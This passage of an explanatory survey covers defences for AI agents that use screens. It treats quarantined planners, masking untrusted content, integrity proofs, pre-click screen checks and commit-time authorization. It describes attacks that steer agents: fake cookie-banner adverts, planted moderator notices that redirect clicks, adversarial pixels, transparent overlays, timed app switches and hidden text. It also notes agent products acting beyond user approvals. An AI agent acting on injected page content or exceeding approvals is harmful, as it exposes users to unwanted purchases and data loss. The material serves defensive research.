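2. *Verify.* Another model call compares that description with a condition in the program, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns a verdict.
3. *Act.* The interpreter follows the branch for that verdict. It might ask the quarantined model for the position of the banner's "Reject" button and click there.

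These programs averaged 41 function calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo, where agents use ordinary tools. Roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

The design guarantees *control-flow integrity*, meaning that only the planner determines which functions can run, in what order and under what conditions. If a grocery review tells the agent to open the account settings, the instruction has no effect, because no model that reads the review can add a step to the program. The split may also help with privacy, which CAPED addressed by masking screenshots. A company's model could write the plan without seeing the screen, while a smaller model on the user's own machine reads the screen.

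Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves smaller models by up to 19%. Without protection and limited to 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. When Claude read the screen for a blind planner, the system solved 28.4% of those tasks on the first attempt and 56.9% at least once in five attempts, which is the source of the 57%.

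The 19% comes from UI-TARS, a small open model. It scored 24.4% without protection, with one attempt per task, and 29.0% in the isolated design, with up to three. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld automatically counts as successes. Without those tasks, and with one attempt per task, UI-TARS solved 17.7% unprotected and 15.0% in the isolated design, so the improvement depends on the extra attempts. A benchmark can reset the computer after each attempt, but a real grocery shop would still have the orders placed in earlier attempts.

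The protected agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A variant that called the planner again before every step used nearly 30 times as many, because each call included the full history.

### How a correct plan can click the wrong thing

Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values that the quarantined model returns. Foerster and colleagues call one resulting attack *branch steering*. For almost every website, their planner's program includes a step that finds and dismisses an expected cookie banner. An attacker who can place an advert on a page the agent will visit can disguise it as a cookie banner. The quarantined model then returns the advert's position, and the program clicks it and arrives at the attacker's site by following one of its own branches.

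They tried two ways of double-checking the quarantined model. Comparing its answer with the page's element tree exposed fake banners in ordinary image adverts, where the tree contains the word "Advertisement". It failed for adverts written in HTML, because the advertiser controls that part of the tree. Asking a model from a different company worked poorly too, because settings that caught the fakes interfered with genuine banners. An advert with carefully altered pixels got past both checks. That attack requires access to the internals of the model that reads the screen, which an attacker can get if the model is open, as UI-TARS is.

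Choudhary and colleagues found a more direct problem in grounding. They asked the whole-task design to upvote a particular post on a copy of a web forum. The program ran the same instructions it would have run without an attack, and correctly requested the position of that post's upvote button. But text planted on the page, disguised as a moderator's notice, led the quarantined model to return the position of a different post's *downvote* button, and the program clicked there. This happened in four of five runs, though they tried only one task.

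They compare this to a classic software attack that overwrites a stored address so that an unchanged instruction runs different code. A written plan can keep the phrase "the upvote button" unchanged, but if a model reads hostile text while matching that phrase to a place on the screen, the attacker can influence where the click lands.

### Hiding only what strangers wrote

A blind planner misses a lot of harmless information, such as menus, field labels and the app's own error messages. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system, UCM, that hides only the parts of a page that its owner can't vouch for. UCM covers each untrusted element with a named placeholder, such as "review:2". The agent sees the rest of the page as usual and plans one step at a time.

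If the agent needs information hidden behind a placeholder, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one of at most ten listed options. UCM rejects any other answer. For example, if the agent asks whether a review mentions mouldy bread, it can receive "yes", but UCM would reject "open the account settings".

In UCM's own tests, which covered 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with the restriction as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the price. Tasks on GitLab were harder because some required free text, such as a contributor's name. In those cases, the user must read and approve the text before UCM passes it to the agent.

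Nikolić and colleagues also tested the system against 12 strengthened injections on GitLab. The attack success rate fell from 17% without a defence to 0% with the system. It was 6% when they deliberately left the element containing the injection unmasked, and 8% when a prompt warned the agent about injections. With so few attacks, the difference between 6% and 8% means little. The 0% result is more informative because the agent never received the hostile text.

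Choudhary and colleagues object that UCM controls the form of an answer but not how the agent uses it. After receiving "yes", the main model is free to decide what that answer should change. Their own system requires the agent to decide this before it asks.

### Committing to one action at a time

Secure-CUA plans step by step, like UCM, but each step is a small program that the agent can't revise after learning what the hidden text contains. Bob's task works like this:

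1. **Mask.** A browser extension covers the review and the adverts with numbered boxes. Tags on the boxes describe the kind of element and its approximate length, but not its content. The form's field labels stay visible.
2. **Commit.** A model called the *actuator* sees Bob's instruction and the masked page. It writes a program that will produce exactly one action. The *runtime*, the trusted software that connects the parts, checks that the program stays within a restricted subset of Python.
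3. **Query.** The program asks for the text in the review's box. A separate model sees that region with the unrelated parts of the page blacked out. It receives the question and the required type of answer, but not Bob's instruction.
4. **Choose the action.** The program produces "type this value into the Description field". The review's text stays with the runtime, and the program handles only a reference to it.
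5. **Locate the target.** A grounding model receives the masked page and the words "Description field", and returns a position. It never receives the review.
6. **Validate.** The runtime checks that the element at that position is an editable text field and that the agent may use it. It also checks that the page hasn't changed in the meantime.
7. **Insert and execute.** The runtime clicks the field and replaces the reference with the review's text.

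The program from the second step would look roughly like this, if the review is in box 7:

```
review = query(7, "What is the full text of this review?", str)
emit(Type("the Description field", review))
```

The customer's text can only fill the variable `review`. If the customer asked for the title field in the review, that request would go into the description with the rest of the text, as Bob requested.

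Copying the review creates a new risk because it puts the hostile sentence in a field of the shop's own form. The runtime therefore masks that field from then on. It also masks other elements where the copied text appears, and records the action in the agent's history without the text.

Secure-CUA allows more uses of hidden text than UCM does. A program can compare the hidden text with words the actuator wrote in advance and branch on the result. For example, it could check several boxes for a certain username and click the one that matches. It can also pass free text into a field or into the final answer to the user without first asking the user for approval. In both cases the text remains hidden from the actuator.

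### Generation integrity and grounding integrity

Choudhary and colleagues state two conditions that every step should meet. At step $t$, let $U$ be the user's instruction, $H_t$ the history, $o_t^{T}$ the trusted part of the screen and $o_t^{U}$ the untrusted part. The committed program determines two functions. One, $f_t^{\text{end}}$, extracts the permitted values from the untrusted part. The other, $f_t^{\text{act}}$, builds an action from those values. *Generation integrity* requires that, for any untrusted content,

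$$\text{Generate}\big(U, H_t, (o_t^{T}, o_t^{U})\big) = f_t^{\text{act}}\big(o_t^{T},\, f_t^{\text{end}}(o_t^{U})\big)$$

Under this condition, the program must decide which values untrusted content can supply, and how each is used, before it reads that content. The content can't affect the chosen action in any other way. For Bob, $f_t^{\text{end}}$ returns the review as text, and $f_t^{\text{act}}$ always types that text into the Description field. An agent that typed the review into the title instead would violate the condition.

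*Grounding integrity* covers the position of the click. Let $a_t$ be the chosen action and $d_t$ the object it is meant for. The condition is

$$\text{Target}\big[\text{Ground}(a_t, (o_t^{T}, o_t^{U}))\big] = \text{Target}\big[\text{Ground}(a_t, o_t^{T})\big] = d_t$$

where Target is the object that actually receives the click or text. The left-hand equality means that untrusted content makes no difference to where the action lands. The right-hand one means that it lands on the intended object. The forum attack broke this condition while the planned action stayed the same.

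Masking directly supports only the left-hand equality. A grounding model that never receives the advert can't be influenced by it, but could still select the wrong one of two neighbouring fields. Secure-CUA's security argument depends on accurate grounding, so the right-hand equality is partly an assumption about the model.

Informally, the main theorem is that if both conditions hold at every step the agent can reach, and every interaction with the app goes through the runtime, then both conditions hold throughout any finite run. This includes runs in which an attacker watches the agent and changes the hostile content between steps.

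The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

- A run with no steps has violated nothing.
- Suppose the first $t$ steps satisfied both conditions. Trusted content then fixes the two functions for the next step, and generation integrity ensures that the action is the one they produce. Grounding integrity ensures that the resulting commands act on that action's target, unless the system rejects the step and does nothing. The runtime executes no other commands, so the first $t+1$ steps also satisfy both conditions.

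The conditions hold for any untrusted content, including content written in response to earlier steps, so an attacker gains nothing by adapting. But the agent's history must stay free of untrusted content. If the review entered the history at one step, the actuator would treat the hostile sentence as trusted at the next, so the runtime removes copied text from its records.

The proof is short because most of the difficulty lies in meeting its conditions. Conversely, Choudhary and colleagues prove that if breaking either condition lets an attacker dictate the outcome of any step, the attacker can chain those outcomes into any sequence the app allows.

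| The guarantee assumes that | If this is false |
|---|---|
| The labels mark all attacker-controlled content as untrusted | Hostile text can reach the actuator or the grounding model |
| The app's developer is honest | A control labelled "Continue" could start a subscription |
| Nobody has tampered with the runtime, the models, the browser or the operating system | An attacker could change the program or the command after the checks |
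| The runtime mediates every action completely | The agent could reach the same effect by a route that the proof doesn't cover |
| The grounding model finds the right control on the masked page | The agent can press the wrong button without any attack |

### What 6,000 ordinary runs measured

Choudhary and colleagues tested whether an agent can still do its job under these restrictions. They used 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of websites. There were 100 tasks each for a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. Three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol) each attempted every task five times, for a total of 6,000 runs of Secure-CUA.

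| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.12% | about 375,000 | about 141 seconds |
| Whole-task plan | 13.17% | 182,000 | 408 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 414,000 | 426 seconds |

On average, Secure-CUA completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected agent but took about three times as long. Results differed greatly between models. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did better than the unprotected agent on all four sites, including by 20.4 percentage points on the shop's administration pages. That improvement may come from masking, which removes clutter, or from giving each model call less to do. With Claude Opus 5, Secure-CUA did worse than the unprotected agent, by as much as 13.4 points on one site.

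The comparison with the whole-task design is somewhat uneven. That design always planned with GPT-5, an older model, while Secure-CUA planned with the three newer ones. The whole-task design also had only one attempt per run and couldn't replan. Some of the gap may come from the models, though a planner that can see most of the page and retry after an error has an obvious advantage.

About a fifth of Secure-CUA's one-action programs queried hidden content, and 47.6% of the queries requested free text. UCM would have required a different question or the user's approval for those free-text queries.

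All 6,000 runs were benign, so they don't show how often attacks succeed against Secure-CUA. The case for its security depends on the proof and on how faithfully the software meets the proof's conditions. Choudhary and colleagues wrote 231 trust-label entries by hand for the four sites, more than half of them for the shop's administration pages. They have so far built and tested Secure-CUA only for the web, and a phone version would need equivalent labels for apps.

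### Deciding what to label as untrusted

The website's owner could supply the labels, since owners know which parts of their pages display other people's content. Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Few owners have a reason to write these rules yet, so UCM can also have a language model write them. The model sees the page's structure with the text removed, so text in a hostile review can't influence whether the model labels it as trustworthy.

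How well this works is disputed. In UCM's own test, the model missed no untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tested the method on 115 captured web pages with two other models. One missed 36.7% of the untrusted free-text elements and the other missed 44.1%. This second test counted individual visible elements rather than groups and covered more sites, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But even a 7% miss rate would undermine a guarantee that depends on every label being right.

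Their system, SA-CUA, instead hides everything by default and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted, so a missing rule makes the agent less useful rather than less safe. It also works from the accessibility tree, which lets it cover desktop applications as well as websites. In the same test, it revealed none of the untrusted free text, but it also hid 56.3% or 76.9% of the trusted web elements, depending on the model that wrote the rules.

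Seip and colleagues also ran the attacks that the Secure-CUA study left out. Their 185 attack tasks fall into three groups, depending on whether the agent can ignore the hostile content, must read it to do the task, or needs a value that the attacker has replaced. The table shows the results with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Tasks | Attack success, unprotected | Completed: unprotected | Whole-task plan | SA-CUA |
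|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile content can be ignored (42) | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Agent must read it (65) | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Attacker replaces a needed value (78) | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| No attack, desktop tasks (36) | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| No attack, UCM's web tasks (99) | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against either protected design. This is weaker evidence for the whole-task plan than it appears, because the injections mostly followed existing test suites and apparently none was written to mislead the model that finds buttons. Misleading that model worked in four of five runs on the forum. SA-CUA's result has firmer support because its planner works from a masked screen and the system blocks clicks in untrusted regions. But SA-CUA completed only about half as many harmless tasks as the unprotected agent. It also used 4.2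 times as many tokens, even with caching, largely because of a long prompt that explains its tools.

A newer model may need this protection less often. On ten of the harder attack tasks, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack with only its standard safeguards, while two phishing emails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Ten tasks are far too few to establish a rate, and Seip and colleagues didn't adapt the attacks to either model.

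### False information through a permitted channel

Secure-CUA's theorem limits how untrusted content can influence an action, but doesn't require the action to be sensible. If Bob's form has both a "Description" and a "Short description" field, the actuator might choose the wrong one on its own. Both integrity conditions would still hold, since no untrusted content caused the mistake.

Secure-CUA would also leave harmful influences visible when they count as trusted content. In the permission-screen tests by Wang and colleagues, the page highlighted and preselected the broad permission option, and agents often accepted it. On a real site, that layout would usually come from the app's developer, so Secure-CUA wouldn't hide it. It also wouldn't hide a free delivery trial that the grocery shop itself had preselected.

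An attacker can also send false data through a channel that the program allows. Nikolić and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the agent queries the quarantined model about each project in turn, "Is this dotfiles?", and acts on the first "yes". If an attacker can plant a project in the list and get the model to return "yes" for it, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. The answer has the correct type, and in Secure-CUA it would also satisfy generation integrity, because the program specified in advance what a "yes" should do. Choudhary and colleagues accept this and say they don't guarantee correct answers.

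Such attacks are harder than ordinary injection because the attacker has to anticipate the task and can't add a new action. Seip and colleagues tested a version of SA-CUA that returned typed answers without checking them and allowed clicks in masked regions. Attacks succeeded in 3.8% of the tasks with replaced values, compared with none for the full system. They ran each task only once, using attacks that had not been tuned to the weakened version.

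The full SA-CUA checks a value before the agent acts on it. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. SA-CUA has a model that hasn't seen the name work out the right package from only the user's request and trusted sources. Ordinary code then compares the two names, and the agent can't use the one from the forum if they differ. The model isn't shown that name because an attacker could put text in it to persuade the model to approve it. An attacker can still cause a mismatch, but can't get an arbitrary name accepted unless a trusted source is also wrong.

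For other values, SA-CUA needs other sources. It can, for instance, compare a recipient's address with the user's contacts or look for a package in an index where only approved maintainers can add names. These measures protect the agent's actions from outside influence, but they don't protect the user's secrets. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could still post something confidential in a public forum.

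Some facts also have only one source. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a user's requirement, when often only the seller's own information shows whether it does. SA-CUA would have to refuse, or the user would have to accept the risk. The substitute loaf presents the same problem. The agent can confirm the price from the shop's own part of the page, but if the user wants bread without nuts, the seller's description may be the only information about the ingredients.

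## When the screen changes or is misread before the click

Even when the agent has chosen the right loaf for good reasons, its tap can land on something else. Suppose the agent takes a screenshot of the checkout page on the shop's website at 0 seconds. The model decides to press "Place order", a monitor approves, and the click arrives at 6.5 seconds. But at 4 seconds, the shop opened a pop-up offering a free delivery trial, with its "Start trial" button where "Place order" had been. The click starts the trial, even though the model and the monitor both decided correctly.

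Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. In the classic version, a program checks that a user may open a file, someone makes the file's name refer to a different file, and the program opens that one instead. Operating systems reduce the problem by letting a program keep a direct reference to the file it checked, or by combining the check and the use in one operation. An agent that clicks on coordinates can do neither, because the click lands on whatever is at that position when it arrives.

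### How long the gap lasts

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks from OSWorld. The gap between the screenshot and the action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks are a small sample, but phone agents have similar delays. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android, depending on the agent and the task. Most of this time goes to the model's reasoning.

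Android delivers a tap to whatever is at its coordinates, even if a different app has come to the front. In one example from Qian and colleagues, an agent was about to send a message when a call came in, and its tap answered the phone. An attacker can cause such a switch with an app that has no sensitive permissions. The user has to ask the agent to use that app, and the attacker has to know roughly how long the agent takes and where the target button will be. Under these conditions, single-tap attacks succeeded every time against all six agents tested. A check on the agent's reasoning wouldn't help, because the reasoning was correct for the screen it received.

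Confirmation dialogs gave some protection. When a dialog about deleting files appeared without context, agents confirmed it in 1 of 60 trials. When the attacker's app had first displayed a message about clearing cached files, they confirmed it in 34 of 60.

Ordinary websites cause the same problem with no attacker involved. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, show an advert on the Forbes home page that loads late and covers part of the area an agent is about to click. They define the error precisely. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent observes it, $s_u$ the state when the action arrives, and $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The action goes wrong when

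$$s_c \neq s_u \;\land\; \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

Both halves have to hold. Pages change all the time, and most changes make no difference to the pending click.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents in 14 situations, five of them on real sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. Seven agents failed in all 14. The other three select elements on the page instead of coordinates, which kept them from clicking on pop-ups and adverts that appeared late. But selecting the right button doesn't help when the information beside it changes. All ten agents still bought a plane ticket after its price had risen from $500 to $700, despite instructions that set a $600 limit.

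### Updating a click without asking the model again

Chen and Wang (2026) found in *One Step, Four Clocks* that when the screen changes before a click, taking a new screenshot and letting the model decide again can make things worse. In one test, an agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B had to click a balloon drifting across the screen at two pixels per second. Its original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials. When the researchers restarted the model on a newer screenshot, it missed in all 100 because the balloon moved out of reach during the second decision. Restarting worked in 98% or 99% of trials when the screen changed once and then stayed still.

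A third approach keeps the decision and uses the latest screenshot to update only the click's position. The update takes about a thousandth of a second, and the updated click hit the balloon every time. It also hit the button every time in a test closer to the grocery order, where a banner moved the button after two seconds and the original click always missed. However, Chen and Wang had to write these updates separately for each task, and an update can't help when the right action itself has changed.

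Updating a click after the screen changes also alters an action that a monitor has already approved. The approval can reasonably still apply if "Place order" has only moved down the page, but the monitor should check the order again if the total has changed as well.

### Comparing two screenshots

Xu's defence, *Pre-execution UI State Verification* (PUSV), doesn't try to repair the click. It takes a second screenshot just before the click and cancels the action if any of three comparisons finds a suspicious change:

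1. **Around the target.** PUSV compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels centred on the planned click. It uses a standard measure of structural similarity, on which 1 means identical, and cancels below 0.92.
2. **The rest of the screen.** Outside that square, it counts the pixels whose brightness has changed noticeably, and cancels if they make up more than 0.2% of the screen.
3. **The list of windows.** It looks for new windows with words such as "security", "alert" or "warning" in their titles.

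Xu tested PUSV against attackers who already had a program running in the user's desktop session without administrator rights. In 135 trials, a notification, dialog or full-screen warning appeared after the first screenshot. In another 45, a hidden window came to the front and covered a "Place Order" button. In a third set of 45, only the contents of a web page changed.

| Change after the first screenshot | Around the target | Rest of the screen | List of windows |
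|---|---|---|---|
| Banner in a corner | Misses it | Detects all 45 | Misses it |
| Warning dialog in the middle | Misses it | Detects all 45 | Can detect it |
| Full-screen warning | Detects 30 of 45 | Detects the other 15 | Not needed |
| Hidden window raised over the button | Detects all 45 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Invisible change inside a web page | Misses it | 1 of 45, by chance | Misses it |

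PUSV cancelled the click in all 180 trials with notifications and windows. It raised no false alarms in 30 runs without an attack and added less than 0.1 seconds per action.

The 100% interception rate is less impressive because many of the intercepted changes were harmless to the click. When Xu ran the same attacks on Claude without PUSV, the corner banners and dialogs, which made up half of the 180 trials, redirected no clicks. The hidden window was the more serious test because it redirected all of Claude's clicks. It worked less often on GPT-4o and never on Qwen3.6-plus, but only because Xu had placed it where Claude tends to click. PUSV detected it with all three models. In these trials, the window list found nothing that the two image comparisons had missed.

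The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence about everyday use. With none in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Xu calibrated the thresholds on a clean Ubuntu desktop where very little moved. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, a 0.2% change is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. A rotating advert on the grocery page could easily change more than that, so PUSV would probably interrupt the agent often unless someone relaxed the threshold.

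### Changes that leave the picture the same

In the web-page trials, the attacker activated a transparent element over the order button. The page looked the same, but clicking the button sent the form to the attacker's address. The attack succeeded in 44 of 45 trials with PUSV running. In the other trial, an unrelated animation triggered the whole-screen comparison. The attack requires a way to alter the page, such as a compromised browser extension.

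Jiang and colleagues watch the page's structure instead of its image. While the model computes its next action, their monitor records any elements added, removed or altered, and any changes in text or size. If it has recorded anything by the moment before the click, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They ran each of the 14 situations ten times with one of the agents. Without a defence, the agent failed in all 14, and a prompt warning it about page updates made no difference. With the monitor, the agent never failed, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

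It should also detect many changes that don't alter the picture, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test it against Xu's transparent element. It can't detect a desktop notification or another program's window, because neither is part of the page. A desktop agent would therefore need both kinds of check.

The monitor tests only the first half of the formula above, whether the page has changed, and not whether the click now refers to something else. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that adverts refreshing on the page can still cause unnecessary interruptions, but they don't report how often.

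### Why a last check leaves a gap

A check just before the click shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it, because the check and the click are still separate operations. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between them. If an ordinary pop-up is equally likely to appear at any moment in a 6.5-second gap, it has a 2% chance of appearing in the last 0.13 seconds.

An attacker can try to aim for that moment. Suppose the agent's planning time is equally likely to be anything from $a$ to $b$ seconds and the remaining window lasts $w$ seconds. The best possible chance of hitting the window is then

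$$\frac{w}{b-a}, \qquad \text{for example } \frac{0.13}{15-10} = 2.6\%$$

The attack was much harder in practice. Jiang and colleagues succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts at a fixed moment and three times in 1,000 attempts at random moments. Real delays evidently don't follow the simple model. Even at these low rates, an attacker whose page many agents visit would succeed occasionally.

The grocery order shows what remains. Suppose PUSV takes its second screenshot at 6.4 seconds, and the click arrives at 6.5.

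| What happens on the checkout page | Result of the comparison | What the click does |
|---|---|---|
| The pop-up opens at 4 seconds and stays | The area around the target has changed; cancel | Nothing |
| The pop-up opens at 4 seconds and closes at 6 | No difference; allow | Places the order |
| The pop-up opens at 6.45 seconds | The second screenshot is too early to include it; allow | Starts the trial |
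| The total changes from $58 to $63 at 4 seconds | Probably too few pixels; allow | Places an order above the limit |
| The agent aimed at the wrong button from the start | No difference; allow | Presses the wrong button |

To prevent the third case, the check and the click must be *atomic*, meaning that nothing can happen between them. Only the software that controls the page can ensure this. Jiang and colleagues propose two functions that browsers could offer. One would briefly freeze the part of the page around the target. The other would let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. A condition that included the total would also handle the fourth case.

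Chrome's own agent already has something similar. In the source code of Chromium, the open-source project Chrome is based on, a final check compares the live page with what the agent last observed. It runs synchronously so that the browser's state can't change further before the action starts. If the check fails, Chromium logs the failure and returns an error instead of acting. The part of the browser that displays the page also checks that the target it has found matches the one the agent observed.

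Tools that work with elements can also delay a click until the element is ready. Playwright, a library for automating browsers, waits until the intended element has stopped moving and nothing covers the point to be clicked. At the grocery checkout, it would wait for the pop-up to close, but would then press "Place order" even if the total had changed in the meantime.

Even an atomic click protects only against changes on the user's own device. The shop's server can still raise a price as the order arrives, unless the order includes the expected total and the server rejects the order if the total differs. The user may also have withdrawn permission during those 6.5 seconds, and comparing screens would not reveal that.

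### Pressing the wrong button on an unchanged screen

The case in the last row of the table needs a different kind of check, because nothing on the screen changed. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 26.3% of the failures it examined to interface information that was invented, outdated or not tied to the element the agent was about to use. The causes included a desktop agent that gave its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels regardless of the actual size, and another that confused taskbar icons with browser launchers.

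Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, treat such errors as a security problem, because an agent that misperceives a button can use its authority on something it never meant to touch. Their guard runs outside the agent. For every click, it receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the agent's written reason, and then makes two separate comparisons:

1. It cuts out the image around the click and compares it with example images of permitted and restricted controls.
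2. It compares the written reason with example sentences describing safe and dangerous actions.

The guard blocks the click if either the stated reason or the image is closer to the restricted examples. In one demonstration, the stated reason was to acknowledge an alert, but the coordinates pointed to a button for resetting an administrator's credentials. The guard blocked the click because of the image, even though the reason looked harmless.

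The guard classifies the button and the reason separately as safe or dangerous, so it doesn't quite test whether they match. If the grocery agent meant to add milk but pressed the button for bread, the reason and the button would both look harmless, and the guard would probably allow the click.

For a larger test, Liu and colleagues took 260 real screenshots from 26 professional applications and simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each. The best version of the guard blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks, but also 11.2% of the correct ones. At these rates, if an agent made 20 clicks in a task and one was wrong, the guard would usually catch the wrong click but also block about two correct ones. The best version's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was 0.915, compared with 0.889 for the image comparison alone.

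The two comparisons fail in different cases. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", which look the same whether the action is harmful or not, the image comparison caught none of the harmful actions, while the comparison of reasons caught all of them and blocked nothing else. But on the professional applications, the comparison of reasons misjudged 24.2% of the correct clicks, and 60% of those in the video editor Premiere. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using it only in workflows where the reasons are informative.

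They also reproduced 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks. The guard blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. They report that only one of the seven was a mismatch, in which the agent clicked "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". The guard blocked the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

Small toolbar icons caused many of the remaining errors. The guard also can't judge the text an agent types, or a series of individually harmless clicks that add up to something harmful. It recognises only the kinds of control and reason included in its examples, so somebody would have to add the trial button to stop the grocery agent from starting a trial. Each check took about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so speed is less of an obstacle than collecting the examples.

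The guard also needs an unaltered screenshot, so it has to capture the screen itself. Liu and colleagues demonstrate an attack in which compromised agent software swaps the images of two buttons before the model receives the screenshot. If the guard received the same altered screenshot, it would mistake one button for the other, as the model did, and approve the click.

### When the agent and the user see different screens

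Even when the screenshot is accurate and the screen doesn't change, the agent can see content that the user doesn't notice. The hidden text described earlier came from a malicious app that drew over other apps. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agents See Differently* that developers can also build such content into an app before release. The user must install the altered app, but the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will later ask for. Across 546 tasks in 13 apps, agents pressed the attacker's chosen control in 67.2% of cases on average. None of the 195 participants noticed the faint text without prompting.

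Checks that look for changes don't detect this attack. The hidden text is in both of PUSV's screenshots, so they match, and a monitor of the page or the windows records no change either. Liu and colleagues' guard might block the click if the attacker's control resembled a restricted one, but it would allow a click on a harmless-looking button, and the hidden text may already have influenced the agent's written reason. A user watching the agent sees it press an odd button with no visible cause.

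In a test with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on tasks that the apps supported, the attack's success rate rose from 43.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 79.1% at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that reasons for longer may return to the planted text repeatedly and treat it as evidence. They considered shrinking or blurring screenshots before the model receives them more promising, since small models that work with coarser images often missed the faint text. But this could also make legitimate small print, such as the terms under a free trial, harder for the agent to read.

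## Old instructions, expired consent and revoked permissions

A permission can lapse without any change on the screen. Suppose the user approves a $47 grocery order, then opens the assistant's settings a minute later and withdraws its permission to buy anything while the agent is still working through checkout. The "Place order" button and the total are unchanged, so comparing screenshots would not reveal that the permission is gone.

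Four different things can go out of date between the user's approval and the agent's tap:

- The user changes the instruction, for example by saying halfway through to leave out the milk.
- The grant expires, or the user withdraws it.
- The approved object changes. The cart that the user approved at $47 now costs $52, or "Home" now refers to another address.
- The agent's memory still holds an old rule, such as permission to spend $100 without asking, after the user has lowered the limit to $60.

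A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others. An expiry date, for example, won't reveal that the cart has changed. It doesn't even fully solve the problem of old grants, because a grant can outlast its task or expire partway through, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out.

### When the user changes the instruction

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web agents during 165 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. They had a model split each instruction into a first version and a later message that added, corrected or removed a detail. They sent the later message after 60% of the number of steps the agent had taken in an uninterrupted run.

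After a message that added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. The agents would probably have failed some of these tasks even with the full instruction from the start. The comparison runs don't show how many, because the agents in them received only the first version of the instruction. The messages also changed only the details of a task and didn't withdraw permission for anything.

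A changed instruction affects a permission check only if somebody turns it into a rule. A monitor that enforces only the $60 limit and the home address will still allow the milk. A cautious design could cancel any pending approval when the user sends a new message, then ask again before ordering. The user would have to confirm one more time, but this safeguard doesn't depend on the agent understanding the message.

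### Checking permission when the effect happens

An agent often reads an approval, prepares a request and sends it some time later. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization*, which moves the decisive check to the moment of the lasting effect. The service that records the effect must find a complete and current justification for it, in the same indivisible operation that records it. A justification has up to five parts:

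| Evidence | What the service checks | In the grocery task |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers exactly this effect | The user approved this order and hasn't withdrawn the approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The cart is the one the user saw |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to finish first has finished | The bank has cleared the card |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | Same items, total and address |
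| Eligibility | This route may still act | The user hasn't cancelled this run of the agent |

All the parts have to belong to the same justification. For an effect $e$ and a set of justifications $\mathcal{C}$, the rule is

$$\text{allow}(e) \iff \exists J \in \mathcal{C} :\ \text{every required part of } J \text{ holds for } e \text{ now}$$

Checking each condition separately is weaker than requiring a single approval to meet them all. Suppose the user approves a cart at revision 7, the shop changes a price, and the user approves revision 8 but then withdraws the second approval. A monitor that looks separately for a live approval and for an approval of revision 8 will accept the first approval as live and the withdrawn one as covering revision 8. It will then allow an order that no live approval covers. Santos-Grueiro built a case like this to test the rule, rather than finding one in a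 real product.

Simpler failures did occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed by the vendors, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, a Cursor installation dialog left out some of the arguments of the command the user was being asked to approve, and OpenClaw let an approval for a run on one machine authorize a run on another.

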